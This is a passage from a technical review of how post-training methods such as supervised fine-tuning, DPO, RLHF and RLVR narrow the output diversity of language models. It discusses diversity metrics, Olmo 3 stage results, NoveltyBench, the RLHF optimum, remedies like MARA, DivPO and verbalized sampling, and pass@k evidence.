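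This measure does not account for meaning. "Visit the castle" and "tour that old fortress" have no words in common but describe the same trip. Repetition within a single answer also lowers the score, even if the answers are completely different from each other.

To compare meanings, researchers use a second network that turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Answers with similar meanings should get embeddings that point in similar directions. For $K$ answers with embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_K$, diversity is the average distance between pairs:

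$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j).$$

The two castle replies are identical, so their cosine is 1. If each has a cosine of 0.3 with the swimming trip reply, the average cosine over the three pairs is 0.53, and the diversity is 1 − 0.53 = 0.47.

The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of different answers. It starts from a table of the similarities between all $K$ answers and divides every entry by $K$. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of that table, which sum to one, describe how the answers group together, and the score is

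$$\exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right).$$

The score is 1 for four identical answers and 4 for four unrelated ones. If two answers are for the castle and two are for swimming, and the two ideas are unrelated, the eigenvalues are ½ and ½ and the score is 2. If three are for the castle and one is for swimming, the eigenvalues are ¾ and ¼ and the score is 1.75, because a rare alternative adds less to the score than a common one.

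Measured diversity also depends on which answers are compared. Guo and colleagues compare answers to many different prompts, using one answer per prompt. A model that tells everyone the same dragon story and the same pirate story could do well on this test, because the two stories differ from each other. Researchers can detect this kind of repetition, as in the kitten-name example, only by comparing several answers to the same prompt.

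In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF models performed better than supervised fine-tuned ones on inputs unlike the training data, but their outputs were less varied, both for a single prompt and across different prompts. Guo and colleagues got different results for preference training and think the choice of tasks probably explains the disagreement.

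### Stage-by-stage losses in Olmo 3

The data that a model has already trained on may matter as much as the tasks. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, could test this because the developers of Olmo 3 released a model from every stage of training. All 13 models in the study have 7 billion parameters. One is the base model, and the other 12 come from three lines of training:

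- Think models learned from about 2.3 million examples of written-out reasoning by two other models, then went through DPO and reinforcement learning.
- Instruct models started from the Think model after its supervised fine-tuning. They then trained on about 2.2 million answers from a wider range of sources, without the reasoning, followed by DPO and reinforcement learning.
- RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with rewards for mathematics, code, instruction following or a mixture.

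Karouzos and colleagues tested the models on 15 tasks, including summarization, programming, mathematics, story writing and questions about contested values. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and removed any written-out reasoning before comparing the answers. The table gives the change in the average embedding distance between answers at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

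| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, so 16 answers from a finished assistant were effectively fewer than two distinct answers. The Think model's Vendi score on grade-school mathematics was 1.3.

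Supervised fine-tuning of Instruct started from a Think model rather than the base model, and raised diversity from 38% to 62% of the base model's level. A second round of training can therefore restore diversity that an earlier round removed, although some of the increase may have come from the new examples.

DPO removed much more diversity from Instruct than from Think, probably because Think had little left by then. This could explain why studies disagree about which method causes the loss, since the drop from DPO depends on how varied the model was beforehand.

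Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's early drop mainly to its data, which contains answers from only two models and so gives Think a narrow range to imitate. This is plausible, but the two lines also differed in their starting points, use of written-out reasoning and mix of tasks, and nobody varied the number of source models alone. Both lines also finished with about a third of their original diversity, so the broader data affected the timing of the loss much more than its size.

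The six RL-Zero models kept nearly all their diversity but gained much less accuracy than Instruct and Think. On GSM8K, they answered 50% to 61% of questions correctly on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. Reinforcement learning may have preserved diversity here partly because it changed the models so little.

The sampling temperature doesn't explain the losses. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at 0.6, but the base model was even more varied at its recommended setting of 1.0, so the real gap may be larger. The table also leaves out any diversity already lost in midtraining.

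### Varied words, similar stories

The diversity measures moved in opposite directions on creative writing. In Think's stories, the score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, but embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and the Vendi score from 6.9 to about 2.6. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that assistants express the same content in varied words. This may be right, but some of the rise in distinct sequences could come from less repetition within each story, since a base model that gets stuck repeating a sentence would also score low.

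Embedding distance can also miss disagreement. "The city should ban cars" and "the city should not ban cars" use almost the same words, so their embeddings may be close. On questions about contested values, the embedding distance between Think's answers was 78% lower than the base model's, but a separate classifier found more contradiction than agreement between them, as it did for the base model. For Instruct, it found slightly more agreement than contradiction. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether Think's contradictions reflect a real range of views or incoherence.

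They also stopped the Think models from reasoning before they answered, to test whether reasoning made the answers less varied. They report that this recovered no diversity on any task, but their own figures show large increases on all three summary tests. On summaries of Reddit posts, embedding distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. However, the summaries were also much worse. On the Reddit posts, an AI judge preferred the model's summary to a reference summary 38% of the time with reasoning and 13% without it.

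Switching off reasoning changed little on the remaining tasks, so the broader conclusion that the narrowing is in the weights is reasonable. Some prompts might still help, since this experiment tried only one change to how the model answers.

### Removing wrong answers

Losing variety is sometimes an improvement. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, argues that the value of variation depends on the task. A model that names ten different capitals of France is wrong at least nine times, but ten different ideas for a birthday party are useful.

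Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects by measuring embedding distance among all 16 answers and then among only the correct ones. If post-training had only removed mistakes, the distance among correct answers would not have changed. The table compares the base model with the finished Instruct model. The last column is the drop among correct answers divided by the drop among all answers.

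| Test | All answers | Correct answers only | Share of drop that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

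On five of the six tests, most of the drop in diversity remained after wrong answers were removed. In their text, Karouzos and colleagues report somewhat lower remaining shares than in the table for IFEval (83%) and mathematics (57% to 64%). For MBPP they report 38%, which in the table is the share that disappears, so they may have swapped the two shares.

The result for HumanEval, the apparent exception, rests on very little data. The base model solved only about 23 of the 164 problems at least once in 16 attempts, and the comparison needs at least two correct programs for the same problem. A milder form of this difficulty affects every row, because the base model's correct answers come from a different and probably easier set of questions than the assistant's.

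Assistants can still offer more choice among good answers. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that preference-tuned models retain more diversity among high-quality outputs, according to Karouzos and colleagues' review of earlier work. This is compatible with the losses in the table. Suppose a base model writes ten different programs, two of which work, while an assistant writes nine working programs that use four different methods. The assistant gives the user four working methods instead of two, although the base model's two working programs may differ more from each other.

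For programs, there is also a more suitable measure than the distance between text embeddings. Shypula and colleagues break each program into structural parts, such as a loop or a comparison, and calculate how many parts two programs share. If two programs have six different parts between them and three are in both, the distance is 0.5. Karouzos and colleagues applied this measure to correct programs only:

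| Test | Base | Instruct | Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| MBPP | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

On HumanEval, Instruct's working programs were as varied in structure as the base model's, though the base model again produced few that worked. On MBPP, each assistant's working programs were clearly less varied than the base model's. Karouzos and colleagues compare Think's 0.53 on HumanEval with 0.89 on MBPP, which exaggerates the difference because the two tests have very different baselines.

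Variety among answers is useful in mathematics, where a model can answer a question many times and take the most common result. Voting in this way over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56% to 80%. It raised Think's by only 0.4 points, but Think was already right 93% of the time and had little room to improve. A fairer comparison is between two models that both got about 49% of the algebra questions right without voting. Voting added 15 points for an RL-Zero model and 7 points for Think with its reasoning switched off. Think's correct answers were about half as varied as the RL-Zero model's.

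In creative writing, by contrast, quality rose while variety fell sharply. The AI judge preferred both finished assistants' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) reports better results for base models, but the two findings may be compatible. Comparing two stories at a time doesn't show whether an assistant writes similar stories for everyone, and random choice tasks require unpredictability.

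### Larger assistants often repeat themselves more

Every Olmo 3 model in the study has 7 billion parameters, so the results can't show whether larger models lose more or less diversity. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 assistants, including several sizes from the same families. It sampled ten answers to each of 1,100 prompts that should have many good answers, such as a request for a riddle or an African capital.

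Two answers counted as different only if a person who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. A story with new names but the same plot therefore counted as a repeat. A classifier trained on 1,000 human judgments was used to label the pairs, and its labels matched human judgments on 79% of a further 100 pairs.

Zhang and colleagues also calculated a utility score that combines variety with quality. It assumes that users ask for another answer 80% of the time after each one, and it gives no credit for repeats. If every answer has a quality of 8 out of 10, ten different answers score 8, but ten versions of the same answer score about 1.8.

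| Assistant | Different answers out of 10 | Utility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 3.25 | 3.93 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 5.10 | 3.24 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 3.20 | 3.39 |

In both families, the small models gave more distinct answers, but the trend wasn't perfectly steady. The Llama model with 405 billion parameters gave more varied answers than the one with 70 billion. The 70-billion model belongs to a later release, so a change in post-training may explain this better than size does. OpenAI's GPT-4o also gave slightly more distinct answers than the smaller GPT-4o mini, at 2.88 against 2.65.

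The utility scores suggest that some of the small models' variety came from low-quality answers. The smallest Llama model gave the largest number of different answers in its family but had the lowest utility. However, the smallest Gemma model scored highest in its family on both measures, so low quality doesn't explain the whole trend.

Karouzos and colleagues cite a similar result from Guo and colleagues, that larger models are often less diverse than smaller ones. Guo and colleagues compared answers to different prompts, so their result is more about the range of a model's language than how often it repeats an answer.

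Neither pattern shows that larger models lose more variety in post-training. NoveltyBench includes no base models, and a large base model may already be less varied than a small one because it assigns less probability to unlikely or garbled text. Suppose, for illustration, that Gemma's 2-billion base model would give 8 different answers and its 27-billion base model 4. Post-training would then have removed 29% of the small model's variety and 24% of the large one's. The large post-trained model would be more repetitive than the small one even though it had lost less variety.

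### One river and many small tributaries

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that each model repeats itself and that different models also give similar answers. They asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". According to Karouzos and colleagues, the wider study found high similarity across many model families and sizes. If so, using a larger model doesn't avoid repetition, though this doesn't mean that repetition gets worse with size.

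*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the time experiment with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The river appeared in 604 of 750 answers, or about 81%. The remaining answers formed no second large cluster and were spread across many rarer comparisons, such as a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier. In a set of answers from the original study, the river appeared in 90% and weaving in 3%. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics the 2026 paper tested.

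Their more serious objection is to the baseline, because Jiang and colleagues compared the similarity of answers to one prompt with that of answers to unrelated prompts. An embedding model will rate two metaphors about time as similar even if one compares time to a thief and the other to a glacier. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared only answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of pairs still exceeded the original study's main threshold for convergence. Pairs in the original study passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real. Without human answers to the same prompts, it's hard to say whether the amount is unusual.

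Base models are missing here too. Writers often compare time to a river, so a base model might make the same comparison in a large share of its answers.

Assistants also sometimes put several ideas into one answer, which complicates measurements of diversity. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, 132 of the 750 answers offered a choice of metaphors. Dhingra writes that current models tend to cover many views within a single answer at the expense of variety between answers. If a base model suggests one holiday destination at a time and an assistant always gives the same list of five, the assistant will look repetitive when whole answers are compared, even though each user sees more options.

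Prompts can also bring out more variety. Zhang and colleagues got more varied answers by keeping earlier ones in the conversation and asking for something different, and Schaeffer and colleagues raised measured diversity through prompting alone. So at least some of the missing alternatives are still available to users who ask for them, though a person who asks once and accepts the first answer will still get the typical one.

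### Base models and assistants at several sizes

Hu and colleagues' calibration results, described earlier, allow a rough comparison of repetition in base models and assistants of the same size. A model's confidence in a multiple-choice answer is the probability that it gives that answer when sampled at a temperature of 1, so average confidence is a crude measure of how often it repeats an answer.

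The Gemma 3 base models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters were well calibrated, so their average confidence must have been close to their accuracy, which was below 50%. The post-trained versions had an average confidence above 90%. At each size, post-training removed roughly nine-tenths of the probability that the base model assigned to other options. Accuracy hardly changed, so it does not explain the rise in confidence.

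The larger Qwen2.5 models lost more diversity. The same calculation gives a reduction of about 45% at 1.5 billion parameters, 71% at 3 billion and 79% at 7 billion. Exam questions have one right answer, so these figures are weak evidence about stories or kitten names. But there is no sign in either family that a larger model keeps more of its base model's variety.

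## Why training objectives narrow the output

The training objectives cause part of the loss of variety. The RLHF objective has an exact solution, so one can calculate how varied a perfectly trained model's answers would be. That variety depends heavily on β, the weight on the KL penalty.

### The best policy under the RLHF objective

For a single prompt, RLHF looks for the answer probabilities $\pi(y)$ that maximize

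$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}\right].$$

Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The terms $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ don't sum to one, so they aren't probabilities yet. Dividing them by their sum $Z$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

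Maximizing the penalized reward is therefore the same as minimizing the KL divergence from $\pi^*$, as *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also shows. That divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the single best policy.

Suppose a user asks for a kitten name and the base model has three candidates. The last column of the table gives the effective number of answers, $\exp(-\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi(y))$. This is the Vendi score's formula with the names' probabilities in place of the eigenvalues.

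| | Milo | Luna | Biscuit | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | |
| Base model | 50% | 40% | 10% | 2.6 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 31.5% | 68.4% | 0.1% | 1.9 |
| Optimum at β = 0.02 | 0.8% | 99.2% | about 0% | 1.05 |

Only 52.5% of people prefer Luna to Milo, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.1. Yet at β = 0.02, the optimal policy suggests Luna to more than 99% of those who ask. Dierking and colleagues warn that when training data comes from users who disagree, a slight majority preference can likewise become a near-universal answer.

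*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer the base model can give keeps a probability above zero. This guarantee is weak, since the probability can still be tiny. In the last row, Biscuit's probability is about three in a trillion.

### Targets with a single peak

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that collapse is often the correct solution to the problem that developers set. When they compare two answers $a$ and $b$ at the optimum, $Z$ cancels and leaves

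$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(b)} + \frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}.$$

With β = 0.001, the coefficient that Bai and colleagues used, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the ratio of the two answers' probabilities by about $10^{43}$. In practice, training stops far short of that, so the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

If two answers have the same reward, the last term is zero and β does not affect their ratio. Suppose a checker accepts both Milo and Luna and rejects Biscuit. The optimal policy then keeps the base model's five-to-four ratio of Milo to Luna, however weak the penalty. Correct answers that are rarer than other correct answers in the base model also stay that way. If the base model gives one correct proof 15 times as often as another, so does the optimal policy.

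GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a target with a single peak, which is fair when the base model strongly favours one answer. In that case, though, the narrowness comes from the base model, so equal rewards at the optimum can't explain why Olmo 3's assistants gave less varied correct answers than their own base model.

A common alternative explanation is the direction of the KL divergence. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), reinforcement learning minimizes the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, while SFT minimizes the forward KL, which swaps the two distributions. Reverse KL penalizes a model heavily for giving answers that the target rarely gives, but only lightly for leaving out good answers. *Beyond Mode Collapse* therefore identifies reverse KL as the reason models settle on one solution.

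GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the direction of KL matters mainly when a model is too simple to match its target. A flexible model can reproduce several peaks with either direction, but if the target has only one peak, a model that matches it perfectly will also have only one. They also show that using forward KL as the penalty changes the target without necessarily broadening it. In the kitten example, a forward penalty with β = 0.02 would still give Luna a probability of about 90%, compared with 99% under the reverse penalty.

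Their remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards instead. The developer sets a threshold for a good answer, and the algorithm takes as its anchor $z$ the good answer that the base model gives most often. Every good answer $y$ then receives

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}.$$

The bonus for a rare answer exactly cancels its lower base probability. With a threshold of 0.8 and β = 0.1, Milo is the anchor and keeps its reward of 0.9, Luna's reward becomes 0.922, and each name ends up with a probability of about 50%. The drawback is that training no longer distinguishes a good answer from a slightly better one.

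In a simple test, the team trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. With ordinary rewards, all but one run ended up giving only one of the numbers, while many MARA runs gave the two about equally often. The benefit was less clear on open-ended requests. After ordinary reinforcement learning, Qwen3-1.7B gave an average of 3.9 or 4.0 different answers, depending on the algorithm. With two versions of MARA, it averaged 4.1 and 4.6, with standard errors of about 0.25, and neither version increased the embedding distance between answers.

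The collapse in the simple test is odd, because the optimum should have kept the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the base model favoured, but the rest evidently settled on 2. The optimum also favours 1, so it can't explain the runs that settled on 2, and the path training took must also have mattered.

### How ties break during training

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that, without a KL penalty, a model can maximize reward by giving the same answer every time, even if several answers tie for the highest reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to maximizing expected reward and says the KL penalty counteracts it but needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that rare successes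 count for more.

Ties also tend to become less even during training. Suppose the model has one adjustable score for each kitten name, and the checker gives Milo and Luna a reward of 1 and Biscuit 0. Each gradient step changes the score for name $y$ in proportion to

$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - \bar r\bigr),$$

where $\bar r$ is the model's average reward. Milo and Luna earn the same reward, but Milo comes up more often, so its score rises faster. By the time Biscuit has fallen from 10% to 0.1%, Milo has risen from 50% to 73% and Luna has fallen from 40% to 27%, although Luna was never wrong.

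Those figures assume exact gradients. Real training estimates them from a limited number of samples, so chance affects the result. If Luna happens to dominate an early batch, it may become the most likely output instead. This would explain why some runs in the 1-or-2 test settled on the base model's less likely number.

The effect isn't always large. Olmo 3's Think and Instruct models went through reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, but on average this stage changed diversity by no more than 5% of the base model's level. The exception was GSM8K, where Karouzos and colleagues found that the stage lowered Instruct's diversity by 37% of the base model's level. They suggest that the reward concentrated probability on the dominant solution method.

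### Few examples and few teachers

Dierking and colleagues note that if each prompt in supervised fine-tuning has one target answer, the loss is lowest when the model always gives that answer. If a prompt has many target answers, the loss is lowest when the model gives each one as often as it appears in the training data. For example, if 100 people each name a kitten and 40 of them choose Luna, a model trained perfectly on their answers says "Luna" 40% of the time.

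SFT therefore doesn't have to narrow a model. Even with one answer per prompt, a model can learn variety if many similar prompts have answers from different people, because it can't predict whose answer will come next. Repeated passes over the same examples weaken this effect, since the model can start to memorize them.

Using only a few teacher models also reduces variety, and Karouzos and colleagues explain the large early drop in variety in Olmo 3's Think model this way. If developers collect all their training answers from two models that both often use the name Luna, the new model will learn that name even from thousands of differently worded prompts. Think's drop exceeded Instruct's on all 15 tasks, including those whose questions hardly overlapped with the training data, which suggests that the answers were too alike, rather than the questions.

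### Rejected answers in DPO

In theory, DPO has the same optimum as RLHF. But if every comparison favours Luna over Biscuit, widening the gap between their log-probabilities always lowers DPO's loss, so the loss has no minimum at any finite gap.

Lowering Biscuit's probability widens the gap more easily than raising Luna's, because the loss depends on the logarithms of the probabilities. Raising Luna from 40% to 45% adds 0.12 to the difference in logarithms, while lowering Biscuit from 10% to 5% adds 0.69, almost six times as much. Karouzos and colleagues review earlier work in which researchers attributed the suppression of rejected answers to this imbalance.

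The damage probably spreads beyond the rejected answers. A real network doesn't have a separate score for every possible answer, so an update against one dull story about a lost dog may also make better ones less likely.

Lanchantin and colleagues found that DPO reduced variety even when the preference pairs were unrelated to it. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation in a fixed format. The model already chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. When they trained it with DPO to prefer correctly formatted outputs to badly formatted ones, variety fell further, although they had not selected any output for its name. Variety fell more when the model generated new preference pairs during training, because those pairs became less varied as its answers did.

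Their own method, Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), keeps the DPO loss but changes the pairs:

1. The model generates a pool of answers to a prompt.
2. A reward model scores them, and a threshold separates a high-scoring group from a low-scoring one.
3. The most unusual answer in the high-scoring group becomes the preferred answer, and the most common one in the low-scoring group becomes the rejected answer.

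Every correctly formatted description of a person earned the same reward, so in this test the team mostly paired unusual people with common ones. Variety was up to 30% higher than in the original model. It was up to 45.6% higher than after ordinary DPO, with no drop in quality. Developers can keep DPO's loss function and still avoid much of the narrowing if they have a measure of variety for selecting pairs.

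### A preference for typical text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the problem to the people who rate answers. They propose that raters prefer familiar, predictable text even when it is no better, which they call typicality bias. In their model, the reward is

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha\log\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x),$$

where α is the strength of the bias (they also include a noise term, which cancels). Substituting this into the RLHF optimum gives

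$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Any exponent above 1 makes the most common answer more common. If the three kitten names are equally good and the exponent is 2, the base model's probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10% become 60%, 38% and 2%.

To estimate α, the team took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal ratings for correctness from HelpSteer, a public set of human ratings. They then tested whether the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability was also rated more helpful, and it often was. When the difference in probability rose from one standard deviation below its mean to one above, an answer's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

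These values can't go straight into the formula, because the team measured the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, the equivalent α is a hundred times smaller. With β = 0.1, a measured α of 0.57 therefore gives an exponent of only about 1.06, rather than the extreme 6.7 that direct substitution would give. The exponent would reach 6.7 only if β were as low as 0.001.

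Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. A clumsy sentence is less probable than a clear one and deserves a lower rating for helpfulness. Raters probably have some bias towards typical text, but the measurements don't establish that this bias is a main cause of mode collapse.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

The team's remedy, verbalized sampling, changes only the prompt. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of a single joke. Even if one joke is the model's most likely reply to a request for a single joke, its most likely reply to this request will contain several.

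On average across the models tested, embedding diversity rose from 11.4% to 21.9% for poems, from 22.2% to 34.7% for stories and from 30.0% to 62.5% for jokes. Human raters also found the results more varied, but quality scores from an AI judge fell by one to three points.

Most of the improvement came from asking for a list. Asking for five jokes without probabilities gave a diversity of 58.8%. Lists without probabilities also produced about two-thirds of the gain for poems and three-fifths for stories. Asking for probabilities helped further.

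*Verbalized Sampling* also reports that more capable models gain 1.5 to 2 times as much, based on comparing two smaller models with two larger ones on poems. The paper's detailed results for the basic method allow the same comparison on all three tasks. The table shows the gain in diversity, in percentage points, over asking for one answer at a time.

| Task | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
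|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 6.4 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 14.8 |
| Stories | 10.4 | 10.2 | 12.4 | 11.2 |
| Jokes | 36.6 | 33.2 | 37.6 | 36.8 |

The smaller model gained more in five of the six comparisons, though often only slightly. The reported trend comes entirely from Gemini's poems. A variant in which the model reasons before writing the list supports the trend better on poems, where both larger models gained at least twice as much as their smaller versions. But on stories and jokes, the smaller models again gained slightly more.

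If the trend were real, larger models might retain more of the variety that post-training hides, or they might just be better at inventing five different poems when asked for a list. Researchers would need the base models behind these assistants to tell these explanations apart, and neither OpenAI nor Google has released them.

The larger model in each pair gave more varied answers on all three tasks, with or without verbalized sampling. NoveltyBench found the opposite pattern in Gemma and Llama, which is another reason to doubt that size has a consistent effect on variety.

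### Which causes depend on size

The formula for the RLHF optimum has no term for model size, so a model with one billion parameters and a model with 100 billion have the same optimum if their base probabilities, rewards and β are the same. Size can still matter indirectly, and some of its likely effects would increase narrowing while others would reduce it.

Raters' preferences are the same whichever model they are rating, but larger base models seem to match those preferences slightly more. *Verbalized Sampling* also measured how often a base model gave the higher probability to the answer that raters preferred. Averaged over four datasets, the larger Gemma and Llama models did so one to two percentage points more often than the smaller ones. Typicality bias might therefore narrow the output of larger models a little more. However, the same result would appear if larger models were better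 at recognizing good answers.

Supervised fine-tuning on a few teachers could also narrow larger models more than smaller ones, because a larger model can usually match the same training data more closely. This would fit the Qwen2.5 results, where larger models lost more of the probability that their base versions had given to other options, but nobody has tested whether the teachers were responsible.

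With checkable rewards, a larger model that makes fewer mistakes at the start should lose less variety than a smaller model trained on the same problems. In the kitten example, Milo's lead over Luna grows only while there are still wrong answers to remove. If Biscuit starts at 1% instead of 10%, with Milo and Luna still at five to four, training Biscuit down to the same 0.1% leaves Milo at 62% and Luna at 38%, instead of 73% and 27%. The larger model could lose this advantage if developers then gave it harder problems, on which it makes as many mistakes as the smaller model did on the easy ones.

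## Whether reasoning training narrows what a model can solve

RLVR clearly makes models more accurate on the first attempt, but researchers disagree about whether it also shrinks the set of problems a model can solve at all. If a model has four ways to solve a problem and training leaves it with one, most users lose nothing. But on a hard problem, a model may find a correct solution only once in fifty attempts, and training that favours its usual answers could stop the model from finding it.

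### One attempt and 64 attempts

Most of the evidence comes from pass@k. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k,$$

and a benchmark score is the average over all its problems. Suppose a test has two problems:

| | Success rate, problem 1 | Success rate, problem 2 | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
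|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.175 | 0.98 |
| Trained model | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Training more than doubled pass@1 but halved pass@64, and the base model was ahead from pass@5 onwards. The base model is therefore the better choice for a programmer who can run every attempt against a set of tests, but not for a student who asks only once.

A third model that solved each problem 45% of the time would have the same pass@1 as the trained model, but its pass@64 would be almost 1. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, therefore attribute a low pass@k to both a high average error rate and large differences in that rate between problems. Training can reduce the average error rate while increasing the differences between problems.

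Since nobody knows $p$ exactly, researchers usually draw $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones and calculate

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

the probability that $k$ answers picked from the $n$ include a correct one. When $k = n = 256$, one correct answer counts as much as 256, so scores at the largest k depend heavily on rare successes.

### Where base models overtake

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared many RLVR models with the models they started from. For mathematics, the team used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialized in mathematics. The six mathematics benchmarks ranged from GSM8K to AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems. The team also tested programming models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter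 model that reads images.

The RLVR models led at small k, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds, even though the base models had no worked examples in their prompts and often produced badly formatted answers.

The reversal also occurred at 32 billion parameters. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the base model of that size led its RLVR version by about 9 points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues describe no trend across the three Qwen2.5 sizes.

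In a more controlled experiment, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition-level problems from the Omni-MATH set. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@256, in percent.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, training problems | Omni-MATH, test problems | MATH500 |
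|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9, 67.2 | 10.2, 69.1 | 34.5, 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1, 66.3 | 25.1, 68.3 | 74.4, 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6, 65.3 | 27.1, 66.6 | 75.4, 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5, 64.3 | 28.3, 63.9 | 76.3, 95.4 |

After 150 steps, pass@1 had more than doubled on all three sets, while pass@256 was within a point of where it started and had risen on MATH500. Most of the loss came later, and by step 450 pass@256 on the test problems was 5.2 points below the base model's, a difference of about 43 of the 821 problems. Those last 300 steps added only 3.2 points to pass@1 on the same problems. When Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, three matched or slightly beat the base model's pass@256 on the test problems. Their claim that base models consistently do better at large k therefore seems too strong for short training runs.

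They also listed which problems each model solved at least once. On AIME24, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems and its RLVR version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On part of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the starting model solved 23 problems and the RLVR model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved.

Two possible remedies did little to help. Raising the RLVR model's sampling temperature until its output was as random as the base model's improved pass@k slightly, but the base model stayed ahead. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, which is meant to keep the model close to its starting point, left pass@1 about the same but unexpectedly made pass@128 much lower.

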